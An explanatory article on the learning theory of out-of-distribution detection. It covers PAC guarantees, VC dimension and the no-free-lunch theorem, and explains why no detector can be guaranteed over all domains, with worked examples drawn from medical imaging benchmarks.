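# Why out-of-distribution detection cannot be guaranteed for all distributions, and which restrictions make guarantees possible

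## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what a guarantee for it would say

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning system in use receives a kind of input that its training data did not contain. An ordinary classifier assigns every input a category from a fixed list, even when none of the categories applies. A detector works beside the classifier and decides, for each input, whether to accept the classifier's answer or hold the input back, usually for a person to look at. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the name to 2017 and groups the task with older, related ones such as anomaly detection and open set recognition.

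In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish the brains of Alzheimer's patients from those of cognitively normal people, using only T1-weighted MRI scans (T1 weighting is a standard MRI scanner setting). They then gave it scans of brains with stroke lesions or large tumours, CT scans, and MRI scans of the heart and abdomen. The network can only label a scan as Alzheimer's or cognitively normal, and neither label applies to a heart.

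An obvious detector uses the network's own confidence and holds an input back if the top category gets a low probability. But a network can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In another of their tests, Gutbrod and colleagues trained a network to name the instruments in video frames of gallbladder operations. When it labelled something a "grasper", its average confidence was 79.07% on familiar footage and 94.04% on footage of robotic kidney operations on pigs, which showed instruments it had not been trained on.

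Which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD) is partly a decision. Gutbrod and colleagues treat T2-weighted MRI scans as a shifted version of the familiar data but CT scans of the same people as OOD, partly because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT. In the mathematical theory, there are two probability distributions, and an input is OOD if it comes from the second, regardless of what the input means.

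### Domains and risks

The training inputs are independent draws from a distribution D_in, and inputs from D_in are in-distribution (ID) data. Once the system is in use, some inputs come from another distribution, D_out, of which the learner has seen no example. The pair (D_in, D_out) is a *domain*, in the terms of Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Each test input comes from the mixture

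(1 − α)·D_in + α·D_out,

where α is the OOD share. If α is 0.1, one scan in ten is foreign.

A detector h accepts an input as ID or flags it as OOD, so it can make two kinds of error. The ID risk, R_in(h), is the probability that it flags an ID input, which is a false alarm. The OOD risk, R_out(h), is the probability that it accepts an OOD input, which is a miss. The total risk weighs them by how often each kind of input turns up:

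R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h).

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) require the system to classify ID inputs as well as detect OOD ones, so misclassifying an ID input adds to the ID risk. Garov and Chaudhuri only require the system to decide whether an input is ID or OOD.

A learner chooses its detector from a set of allowed rules, the *hypothesis class* H, such as all the rules that a network of a given design can compute. Sometimes no rule in H has a total risk of zero, so a guarantee cannot reasonably require the learner to find one. The guarantee instead uses the *excess risk*, which is the total risk of the chosen detector minus the lowest total risk that any rule in H could reach on the same domain.

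### Two ways of scoring a detector

Most detectors compute a score that is higher for inputs that look more ordinary, and the user sets a threshold below which the system flags an input. This gives two ways to measure a detector's quality, by its risk at one chosen threshold or by a number that summarizes its ranking of inputs over all thresholds. A made-up example with only four possible inputs shows how the two measures differ.

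| Input | Probability under D_in | Probability under D_out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: typical brain MRI | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b: brain MRI from an unusual scanner | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| c: brain MRI with a tumour | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| d: heart MRI | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With a lenient threshold of 0.3, the detector accepts a, b and c. It raises no false alarms, so R_in is 0, but it misses every tumour, so R_out is 0.5. With a strict threshold of 0.6, it accepts only a, so R_in is 0.2 and R_out is 0. The better threshold depends on α, the fraction of inputs that are foreign. If α is 0.1, the total risk is 0.05 with the lenient threshold and 0.18 with the strict one. If α is 0.5, the risks are 0.25 and 0.10, so the strict threshold is better. The two risks are equal at α = 2/7. A learner that has seen only ID data cannot estimate α.

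A small excess risk means little if even the best rule in H is poor, as the same numbers show. If H contains every possible rule on the four inputs, the rule "accept exactly a and b" has a total risk of zero, so the excess risk of any detector equals its total risk. But if H contains only thresholds on this score, no rule in H can separate b from c. At α = 0.1 the lowest reachable risk is then 0.05. The lenient detector attains it, so its excess risk is zero even though it misses half of all foreign inputs.

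The second measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve" (many papers write AUROC). It is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(r(x) > r(x′)) + ½·P(r(x) = r(x′)), with x from D_in and x′ from D_out,

where r is the score. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss 0.5. In the example, a outscores both foreign inputs and contributes 0.8. Input b outscores d, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and ties with c, which adds half of another 0.10. The AUC is 0.95. Neither α nor any threshold enters into it, which is convenient when both are unknown. It is also why a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can let half of the foreign inputs through at the threshold that keeps all the familiar ones.

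Real detectors show the same gap. Prangon, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities*, trained a network on kidney CT and brain MRI and tested it on chest X-rays. When the detector used the network's confidence as its score, the AUC was 0.90, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images it flagged only 65.8% of the X-rays. With the same network, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance (roughly, how far an input's internal features lie from the centre of the familiar data, allowing for its spread) reached an AUC of 0.9998 and flagged every X-ray.

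Gutbrod and colleagues tested another detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. With the threshold again set to keep 95% of familiar images, it accepted about 51% of the OOD images from the nearer, harder kinds, averaged over their three benchmarks, so we cannot conclude that the distance solves the problem. A benchmark score also covers only the domains in the benchmark, while someone who installs a detector in a hospital wants a guarantee about domains that nobody has tested.

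### What a learning guarantee promises

The standard form for such guarantees in learning theory is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. It goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) and to earlier statistical work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The relevant version here is "agnostic" PAC learning, which does not assume that the class contains a perfect rule.

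In words, the user picks a margin of error ε and a tolerable probability of failure δ. The theory then supplies a sample size such that, whatever distribution the data come from, a learner with that many labelled examples will very probably return a rule almost as good as the best in the class. "Very probably" means with probability at least 1 − δ, and "almost as good" means within ε. In symbols, following the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*, a class H is agnostically PAC learnable if there are an algorithm A and a function m_H(ε, δ) such that for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every sample size m ≥ m_H(ε, δ),

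L_D(A(S)) ≤ min L_D(h′) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here S is a sample of m labelled examples from D, L_D is the risk under D, and the minimum is over all rules h′ in H. The sample size is fixed before the distribution, so the same size must work for every distribution.

For a finite class of rules, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive a sufficient number of labelled examples, 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², where |H| is the number of rules. This number does not depend on the distribution. With four possible inputs, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible detectors, so for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the formula gives 6,457 examples.

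Most interesting classes are infinite, and for them the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replaces the count. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, one class consists of the rules that accept the numbers inside some interval on a line and reject the rest. For any two points, some interval contains both, another only the left, another only the right, and another neither, so the VC dimension is at least two. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. The VC dimension of the class is therefore exactly two, although the class contains infinitely many rules.

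The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable guide to the VC dimension. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of rules that follow the sign of sin(θx). These rules have only one parameter, θ, but their VC dimension is infinite because a fast enough wave can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. The central theorem of the field is that a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

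### A sample with half of the problem missing

This all requires the sample to come from the same distribution on which the rule is later evaluated. The rule's error rate on the sample then estimates its risk, and with enough examples the estimates are accurate for every rule in the class at once. If a learner could get labelled draws from the test mixture, OOD detection would be ordinary classification with two labels, and the 6,457 examples would be enough for any domain on the four inputs.

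In OOD detection, the training sample comes only from D_in, but part of the score depends on D_out. Garov and Chaudhuri describe this as broadly PAC learning with all the examples of one label removed before training. The remaining examples are enough to estimate R_in but not R_out.

For example, suppose that each scan reduces to a single number and that the familiar scans fall between 2 and 5. The interval from 2 to 5 accepts the whole training sample, and so does the interval from 0 to 1,000, so both have an ID risk of zero. If the foreign scans fall near 7, the narrow interval rejects all of them and the wide one misses all of them. If they fall between 3 and 4, both intervals miss all of them. More training data will not help to choose between the intervals, since every further familiar scan lands inside both. The usual method of picking a rule with the fewest errors on the sample does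 not help either, because the rule that accepts everything makes no errors there, even though its total risk is α. Any preference for the narrow interval has to come from an assumption about where foreign data lie, and that assumption must be built into the learner because the sample cannot supply it.

In the problem as Fang and colleagues pose it, the learner has no OOD images at all. Practical work often relaxes this condition. Gutbrod and colleagues, for example, tuned the settings of the methods they compared on a validation set that included OOD images, and the method that performed best also used such images to fit its weights.

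A guarantee for OOD detection has the same form as the PAC guarantee, but it covers every domain in a stated set, the *domain space*, instead of every distribution. The learner knows the set but not which domain it faces. It receives a sample drawn from D_in and must return a detector whose total risk R_α is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the lowest in the class. Weaker versions let the sample size depend on the domain. For the matching AUC guarantee, Fang and colleagues require the expected shortfall from the best reachable AUC to shrink to zero as the sample grows. The strongest guarantee of this form would take the set of all possible domains as its domain space, and would be the counterpart of the guarantee that supervised learning already has.

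In their survey, Yang and colleagues described the theory of OOD detection as "largely underexplored". In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that if a hypothesis class gives the learner a real choice between accepting and flagging inputs, OOD detection is not PAC learnable over all domains. A guarantee is possible only when the domain space and the hypothesis class meet special conditions.

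## Guarantees for every distribution, for one distribution and for a family

Restricting the distributions that a guarantee covers is an old idea in learning theory. In supervised learning, where every example has a label, a guarantee can cover every distribution, one known distribution, or every member of a stated family. *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (Kulkarni, 1989) defines all three kinds of guarantee. In each, the inputs come from a distribution P, and the *target*, an unknown rule from a given class, determines their labels.

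| Guarantee | What the learner knows about P | What one learner and one sample size must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-free | Nothing | Every distribution and every target |
| Fixed-distribution | P itself | Every target, under P only |
| Family | That P belongs to the family | Every distribution in the family and every target |

A family guarantee requires a single learner for the whole family. Supplying a separate learner for each P is easier, but then the user has to know P to pick the right one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) treats these as two variants of distribution-specific learning.

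A learner given D_in, D_out and the OOD share α could work out the best detector without any data. Given only D_in, it would gain no information from a sample of D_in. The useful guarantees therefore cover a family of distributions, the domain space, rather than a single distribution or every distribution.

The term "distribution-dependent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A guarantee can hold only for a stated family and promise nothing elsewhere. Or an error bound can hold for every distribution but vary in size from one to the next. For example, consider a learner that memorises the labels it sees, on a countable set of inputs. It can err only on inputs that it has not seen, so after m examples its expected error is at most

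Σ p(x)·(1 − p(x))^m,

where p(x) is the probability of input x. If ten inputs are equally likely, 50 examples bring this bound down to 0.5%. If a thousand inputs are equally likely, the same 50 examples leave it at 95%.

Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2020) point out that a distribution-free guarantee bounds only the upper envelope of the learning curves over all distributions, so the error on a particular distribution may fall much faster. OOD theory instead restricts its guarantees to a stated family of distributions, and they provide no bound outside that family.

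### Why supervised learning can do without assumptions about the distribution

A distribution-free guarantee is possible partly because the learner is judged only against the best rule in its class, however poor that rule is. Another reason is that the sample and the test inputs come from the same distribution. A kind of input that is missing from a large sample is probably rare among the test inputs too, so mistakes on it add little to the average error.

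The last step is to show that error rates on the sample are probably close to the true risks. For one rule, chosen in advance, the fraction of errors among m examples behaves like the fraction of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, the probability that this fraction differs from the true risk by more than ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). With |H| rules, the probability that at least one differs by more than ε/2 is at most |H| times this bound. Setting 2|H|·exp(−mε²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², the number of examples in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. Lecture notes from ENS Lyon use the same derivation.

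Once every estimate is within ε/2 of the true risk, the learner can return the rule with the fewest errors on the sample. This rule's true risk is at most ε/2 above its sample error. Its sample error is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, which is at most ε/2 above the best rule's true risk. The excess risk is therefore at most ε, whatever the shape of P.

For an infinite class we cannot multiply by |H|. But on a given set of m points, two rules differ only if they label some of the points differently, so we can count labellings instead of rules. Intervals on a line can label m points in m(m + 1)/2 + 1 ways. For 100 points, that is 5,051 of about 10³⁰ possible labellings. In general, if the VC dimension is d, the number of labellings grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d in m, so multiplying it by the exponentially small probability still gives a product that goes to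 zero as m grows. This bound holds wherever the points lie, so again it does not depend on P.

The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* is the full form of the link between finite VC dimension and learnability. For a class of yes-or-no rules, and leaving aside technical conditions on measurability, the following are equivalent:

- The VC dimension of the class is finite.
- The class has *uniform convergence*: for any ε and δ, some fixed sample size brings the sample errors of all its rules within ε of their true risks, with probability at least 1 − δ, under every distribution.
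- The class is agnostically PAC learnable.
- Any learner that returns a rule with the fewest errors on the sample is a successful PAC learner.

Up to constant factors, the number of examples that a learner needs is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

### Why no learner works for the class of all rules

The learner has to be compared with a limited class of rules, because the classical *no-free-lunch theorem* applies when the class contains every possible rule. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, for any learner and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule has zero error, but the learner's error after m examples is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

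The proof picks 2m inputs, makes them equally likely and labels each one by a coin toss. A sample of m examples reveals at most m of the labels, so at least half of the inputs remain unseen. Any prediction on an unseen input is wrong with probability 1/2. The expected error, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one labelling has an expected error of 1/4 or more. Since the error for that labelling lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of at least 1/4, it is at least 1/8 with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8)/(1 − 1/8) = 1/7.

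If there are infinitely many possible inputs, this construction works for every m, so the class of all rules is not PAC learnable. The same construction shows that no class of infinite VC dimension is PAC learnable, since such a class can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for OOD detection.

In the proof, we choose the distribution after fixing the sample size. On a countable set of inputs, the memorising learner's expected error shrinks to zero under each fixed distribution as the sample grows. But for any sample size, some distribution spreads its probability over so many inputs that a sample of that size is too small.

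### One known distribution

A learner that knows P can measure the distance between two rules as the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from P. A set of rules is an *ε-cover* of a class if every rule in the class is within distance ε of some member of the set. In *Learnability by Fixed Distributions* (1991), Benedek and Itai proved that a class is learnable under P if and only if it has a finite ε-cover for every ε above zero.

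The learner uses its knowledge of P to build an ε/2-cover, then returns the member with the fewest errors on the sample. This works because some member has a true error of at most ε/2, and picking a good rule from a finite list is easy. In Kulkarni's statement of the theorem, (32/ε)·ln(N(ε/2)/δ) examples are enough, where N(ε/2) is the size of the smallest ε/2-cover. Every learner needs at least log₂((1 − δ)·N(2ε)) examples.

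Knowing P can make a class learnable when it otherwise would not be. Take the class of rules that each accept finitely many numbers in the interval from 0 to 1 and reject the rest. For any finite set of points in the interval, and any subset of those points, the class contains a rule that accepts exactly that subset. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no distribution-free learner exists for it. Under the uniform distribution, however, every finite set has probability zero. The rule that rejects everything then agrees with every other rule in the class with probability 1, so it forms a cover by itself, and a learner can return it without seeing any data.

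Kulkarni also discusses this class with one more rule, which accepts the whole interval. Under the uniform distribution, a single example is now enough, because the target is the whole interval if the label is "accept" and a finite set if it is "reject". The general formula gives 3,391 examples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so it can greatly overestimate the number needed. But a learner that returns any rule without errors on the sample can fail completely. If the target is the whole interval, the finite set of sample points fits the sample perfectly but is wrong about the next input with probability 1. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that a class can be learnable under one distribution without having uniform convergence, so the fundamental theorem does not hold when the distribution is fixed.

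Knowing P can also reduce computation. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, gives the example of rules built from conjunctions, which require several bits of the input to have particular values. If the bits are fair coin tosses, a conjunction of 20 bits holds for about one input in a million, so the learner can ignore it. Under an arbitrary distribution, the same conjunction might hold half the time.

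But this guarantee depends on P being correct. Kulkarni considered the family of all mixtures (1 − η)·P₀ + η·Q, where P₀ is a known distribution, Q is arbitrary and η is at most a small number λ. For any λ above zero, however small, a class is learnable over this family only if its VC dimension is finite, just as for the set of all distributions. This is because Q can be one of the difficult distributions from the no-free-lunch theorem.

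A limited guarantee may still be possible. In the example of finite subsets, with P₀ uniform and λ = 0.01, the rule that rejects everything errs on at most 1% of inputs, whatever Q is. The guarantee can therefore hold for margins of error of 1% or more, but it fails for much smaller ones.

### Families of distributions

Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class is learnable over a family of distributions if and only if, for every ε, a single number bounds the size of the smallest ε-cover under every distribution in the family. The conjecture holds for a single distribution and for the set of all distributions, where the condition is equivalent to finite VC dimension. Kulkarni confirmed it for several other families, such as all mixtures of a finite number of distributions.

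Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues (1994) refuted the conjecture in *A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability* with a counterexample showing that bounded covers, though necessary, are not sufficient. Hopkins and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which each input is an infinite string of symbols x₁, x₂, x₃, …, each 0, 1 or 2. The rule f_i accepts a string if x_i = 0. Under the distribution D_i, the symbol x_i is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every other symbol x_j is 0 with probability e_j, 1 with probability e_j, and otherwise 2, where e_j = 1/log₂(j + 255). The probabilities e_j start at 1/8 and shrink very slowly as j grows.

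The covers are finite, and the same size limit holds for every D_i. Under D_i, a rule f_j with large j ≠ i almost never accepts anything, so one such rule can cover all the others.

But the learner does not know i. Suppose that the distribution is D_i and the target is f_i. Every accepted string then has a 0 at position i, and every rejected string has a 1. At another position j, the same pattern appears by chance in all t examples with probability (e_j)^t. These probabilities are tiny, but the e_j shrink so slowly that the sum over all positions is infinite. So for any t, a false match is almost certain if we allow enough positions. Hopkins and colleagues choose the probability of each i so that, given the sample, all matching positions are equally likely to be the true one. The learner then picks a wrong position at least half of the time, and the rule for a wrong position errs on half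 of the inputs.

With ten examples, we have to search roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ positions before we expect one false match, so this is hardly a model of a practical problem. But it does show that a cover is useful only to a learner that can identify the distribution it faces well enough, a condition that a bound on covers leaves out.

Hopkins and colleagues therefore ask how well a learner can estimate the distances between rules from unlabelled inputs. Bounded covers are sufficient for learning if the estimates are good for a set of rules that the learner can identify and that very probably includes the target. Every learnable family also allows good estimates on a set that very probably includes the target, but the learner may be unable to tell which rules belong to it. Learnability lies strictly between these two conditions. *Relatively Smart*, a 2026 paper on learners that know only the family,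 points out that standard methods can fall behind when unlabelled inputs reveal the distribution, because they do not use this information.

No exact criterion in the style of the VC dimension exists. Lechner and Ben-David (2023) proved this in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, using distributions in which one fixed input has probability 1 − η and always has the same label. The remaining probability η is spread evenly over 2n inputs with arbitrary labels. By the no-free-lunch argument, a learner needs at least n examples to reliably get its error below η/8.

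We can combine these distributions for η = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on into one family, with n growing as fast as we like as η shrinks. The family is learnable, because a learner allowed an error of ε can ignore the hard part whenever η is below ε. But as ε shrinks, the sample size the learner needs grows as fast as n does.

A dimension would have to provide, for each value 1, 2, 3 and so on, a formula that bounds the sample size for every family with that value. For any such list of formulas, we can make n grow so fast that the sample size eventually exceeds them all. Lechner and Ben-David also rule out a test for learnability alone that relies on finite pieces of evidence, as the test for infinite VC dimension does. The later *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2026) rules out even dimensions that may vary with ε, though for the task of learning the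 distribution itself.

*A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) extends a learner for a simple family of distributions to distributions that a shallow decision tree can split into members of that family. Someone must still find a suitable family and prove that it is learnable. All of these results also assume labels from both categories, which an OOD learner does not have. Garov and Chaudhuri define a VC dimension for domain spaces and show that detection can be impossible to learn even when this dimension is 1.

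### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

All the guarantees so far fix the sample size before the distribution is chosen. Garov and Chaudhuri call this *uniform* learnability and add a weaker notion for OOD detection. In both, the learner knows ε, δ, the domain space and the OOD share α, and draws inputs one at a time from D_in.

OOD detection is uniformly learnable over a domain space if there are a learner and a function N(ε, δ) such that, on every domain in the space, the learner draws at most N(ε, δ) inputs and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a detector whose excess risk is at most ε. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if some learner meets the same accuracy requirement on every domain and stops with probability 1. The number of inputs it draws may depend on the domain and on chance, with no common bound.

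In Fang and colleagues' setting, the learner does not know α. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that knowing α does not affect learnability if the domain space is *realizable*, meaning that on every domain the allowed detectors can get arbitrarily close to zero risk. Knowing α can affect learnability in other domain spaces.

Suppose all inputs are whole numbers. Familiar inputs are drawn with equal probability from an unknown finite set A, and foreign inputs come from outside A. A learner that accepts only the numbers it has seen, like the memorising learner, never accepts a foreign input. Its false alarm rate is the probability that the next familiar number is new. After 50 draws, this is about 0.5% on average if A has ten members and 95% if A has a thousand. No sample size is large enough for every A, and a no-free-lunch argument shows that no other learner can avoid this problem, so detection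 is not uniformly learnable here.

However, the learner can check its progress by drawing a fresh batch of inputs and counting how many of the numbers are new. If few enough are new, it stops. Otherwise it adds the batch to its memory and checks again with a larger one. To keep the total probability of stopping too early below δ, it can allow an error probability of δ/2 for the first check, δ/4 for the next and so on. Because A is finite, the learner will eventually have seen all of it and will stop, so detection is non-uniformly learnable.

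Textbooks use "non-uniform" in another sense. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's definition, the sample size may depend on the rule the learner is compared with, but it must work for every distribution. For example, each polynomial gives a rule that accepts the numbers where the polynomial is positive. The class of all such rules has infinite VC dimension, but the rules from polynomials of degree three or less have finite VC dimension. A learner can therefore be guaranteed to do nearly as well as any cubic rule, with a number of examples that depends on the degree but not on the distribution P.

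*Universal consistency* is weaker still. It requires only that the learner's excess risk shrink to zero under every distribution, at a speed that may depend on the distribution.

| Notion | What the sample size may depend on | Must the learner know when it has enough data? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform learnability | ε and δ | Yes, in advance |
| Non-uniform learning in textbooks | ε, δ and the competing rule | No |
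| Non-uniform learnability of OOD detection | ε, δ, the domain and chance | Yes, when it stops |
| Universal consistency | ε, δ, the competing rule and the distribution | No |

In supervised learning, the requirement to stop makes learning only a little harder if some rule can reach zero error. A consistent learner can test its current rule on fresh labelled examples and stop when the error rate is low enough. An OOD learner can test only its false alarm rate this way. That limitation did not matter in the whole-number example, because foreign inputs never come from A and the learner accepts only numbers it has seen.

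Garov and Chaudhuri give a general condition for non-uniform learnability that also treats the two errors unequally. On each domain, the false alarm rate must shrink to zero as the sample grows, at any speed. The miss rate must be guaranteed to be at most ε after some number of draws that is the same for all domains. The learner can tell from its data when the false alarm rate is low enough, but the limit on the miss rate has to come from the domain space.

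## Why no detector can be guaranteed over all distributions

An OOD detection learner is trained only on samples from D_in. If two domains have the same D_in and differ only in their OOD inputs, their training samples follow the same distribution. Given the same sample, the learner therefore returns the same detector for both domains, or the same distribution over detectors if it is randomized. A guarantee can cover both domains only if a single detector is close to optimal on both.

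Let E₁(h) and E₂(h) be the excess risks of a rule h on the two domains, and suppose that E₁(h) + E₂(h) is at least g for every rule. The learner's output has the same distribution in both cases, so its two expected excess risks also add up to at least g, and at least one of them is g/2 or more. This holds for any number of training examples.

The bound stays at g/2 however much data is collected, because both candidates produce the same samples. Statisticians often prove lower bounds by comparing two candidates, but usually the candidates' samples differ slightly, so the candidates can be told apart with enough data and the bound shrinks as the sample grows.

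### What a learnable domain space must satisfy

Fang and colleagues turn this requirement into a *compatibility condition*. Because their learner does not know the OOD share α, their domain space contains each pair (D_in, D_out) with every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Group the domains by their ID distribution. The condition holds if, for every group and every ε above zero, the class H contains one rule h with

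R_in(h) ≤ R*_in + ε and R_out(h) ≤ R*_out + ε

on every domain in the group. Here R*_in is the lowest ID risk that any rule in H can reach on the domain, and R*_out is the lowest OOD risk. Two different rules may attain these minima, and then the condition can fail.

Fang and colleagues prove that compatibility is sufficient for learning if the input space is bounded and the domain space contains only finitely many ID distributions, each with any number of OOD distributions. With enough data, a learner can identify the ID distribution and return the rule for the domains that share it. Its expected excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

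They also state that compatibility is necessary in this case. That is true if each ID distribution comes with finitely many OOD distributions, but if there are infinitely many, a learner can sometimes succeed without compatibility by choosing its rule at random. For example, let the ID distribution be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let each OOD distribution put all its probability on one number between 2 and 3. Each rule in H accepts the ID interval and exactly one number z between 2 and 3. No single rule works for every OOD distribution, because each rule wrongly accepts its own z. But a learner can set z to 2 plus its first training input, which has probability zero of equalling the OOD number, whatever that number is. This exception does not affect the impossibility proofs below, which need only one or two OOD distributions.

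For a single pair (D_in, D_out), compatibility reduces to an equation, the *linear condition*:

R*_α = (1 − α)·R*_in + α·R*_out for every α,

where R*_α is the lowest total risk in H. The left side is never smaller than the right, since no rule has a lower ID risk than R*_in or a lower OOD risk than R*_out. The two sides are equal only if one rule can be nearly the best at both tasks. To see this, take α = 1/2. If a rule's total risk is within ε of the right side, its ID and OOD risks must each be within 2ε of their minima.

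A learner that does not know α can succeed only if this equation holds. The sample contains no information about α, so the learner's choice of detector cannot depend on α. For a given sample size, let A be the learner's expected ID risk and B its expected OOD risk. Its expected total risk is then (1 − α)·A + α·B, which is linear in α. If the excess risk shrinks to zero for every α as the sample grows, these linear functions converge to R*_α, so R*_α must also be linear in α. It equals R*_in at α = 0 and tends to R*_out as α approaches 1, which gives the equation.

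In their 2022 conference paper, Fang and colleagues plotted both quantities for a detector that scores each input by a smoothed maximum of the network's outputs, using sample sizes of 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000. When D_in and D_out overlapped, the lowest reachable risk followed a bent line, which the detector's straight lines could not match. When there was a gap between the two distributions, the lowest reachable risk also followed a straight line.

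For a single pair, the linear condition is also sufficient. Given a sample of size n, the learner can, without using the data, return a fixed rule whose ID and OOD risks are both within 2/n of their minima.

The linear condition can fail even without overlap. In the earlier example with four kinds of scan, suppose H contains only thresholds on one score. The lenient threshold has an ID risk of 0 and an OOD risk of 0.5, and the strict one has risks of 0.2 and 0. The minimum ID and OOD risks are therefore both zero, so the condition requires the lowest total risk to be zero for every α. But the lowest total risk is the smaller of 0.5α and 0.2(1 − α), which peaks at 1/7 when α = 2/7. A learner that picks the lenient threshold with probability q has an excess risk of 0.2(1 − q) at α = 0 and close to 0.5q when α is near 1. The larger of 0.2(1 − q) and 0.5q is at least 1/7 for every q.

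The score causes the problem in that example, and a class with more rules would solve it. Adding rules does not help if D_in and D_out overlap.

### The theorem for all domains

Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable over the total space if H contains one rule that accepts some input and another that flags the same input. The proof uses a domain with only one possible input.

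1. Choose an input x that some rule h₁ accepts and another rule h₂ flags.
2. Let D_in and D_out both put all their probability on x. If the system also has to classify familiar inputs, let the correct class be the one that h₁ assigns to x.
3. On this domain h₁ makes no errors on familiar inputs, so R*_in = 0, and h₂ never misses a foreign input, so R*_out = 0. The linear condition then requires R*_α = 0 for every α.
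4. Every rule either accepts x, which gives a total risk of at least α, or flags it, which gives a total risk of 1 − α. The lowest total risk is therefore the smaller of α and 1 − α, which is above zero for every α strictly between 0 and 1.
5. The linear condition fails on this domain. The total space contains the domain with every α, so no learner can succeed on the total space.

The same domain gives a lower bound on a learner's worst-case excess risk. The learner's sample is n copies of x whatever α is, so the probability p that it flags x does not depend on α. We ignore errors in naming the class. For α below 1/2, the best rule accepts x, and the learner's expected excess risk is p(1 − 2α), which approaches p as α goes to 0. For α above 1/2, the best rule flags x, and the expected excess risk is (1 − p)(2α − 1), which approaches 1 − p as α goes to 1. Either p or 1 − p is at least 1/2,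 so no learner can guarantee an excess risk below 1/2. A learner that ignores its data and tosses a fair coin does as well as any other in the worst case.

A guarantee can be impossible even when the hypothesis class is small. Suppose H contains only two rules, "accept everything" and "flag everything". In supervised learning, the formula for finite classes shows that 4,794 labelled examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. In OOD detection with an unknown α, no number of familiar examples is enough, because the better rule depends only on whether α is below 1/2, which those examples don't reveal. The theorem does not apply if all the rules in H flag exactly the same inputs, but then the learner has nothing to decide about detection.

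### Partial overlap

In the one-point domain, familiar and foreign inputs are identical. In a milder example, D_in is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and D_out is uniform on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. Everything below 0.5 is familiar and everything above 1 is foreign. Between 0.5 and 1, the two densities are equal, so the best rule accepts every input there if α is below 1/2 and flags them all if α is above 1/2.

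| OOD share α | Total risk if the detector accepts up to 1 | Up to 0.75 | Up to 0.5 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose the learner flags, on average, a fraction q of the overlap. Half of all familiar inputs and half of all foreign inputs fall there, so the learner's ID risk is at least 0.5q and its OOD risk is at least 0.5(1 − q). The excess risk is at least 0.5q at α = 0, and as α approaches 1 it approaches a value of at least 0.5(1 − q), so the larger of the two is at least 1/4. The detector that accepts everything up to 0.75 achieves this bound. With a million training inputs, the learner could locate the end of the familiar data at 1 very accurately, but it still could not determine whether to flag an input of 0.8.

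Any overlap has a similar effect. If D_in and D_out have densities f_in and f_out, the total risk of every rule is at least

∫ min{(1 − α)·f_in(x), α·f_out(x)} dx,

because at each x a rule must pay for either the familiar inputs it flags or the foreign inputs it accepts. The integral is above zero whenever the two distributions overlap and α is strictly between 0 and 1. If H can also bring the ID risk and the OOD risk to zero separately, the linear condition fails. This is an easy requirement to meet, since "accept everything" and "flag everything" are enough when the task is only to detect.

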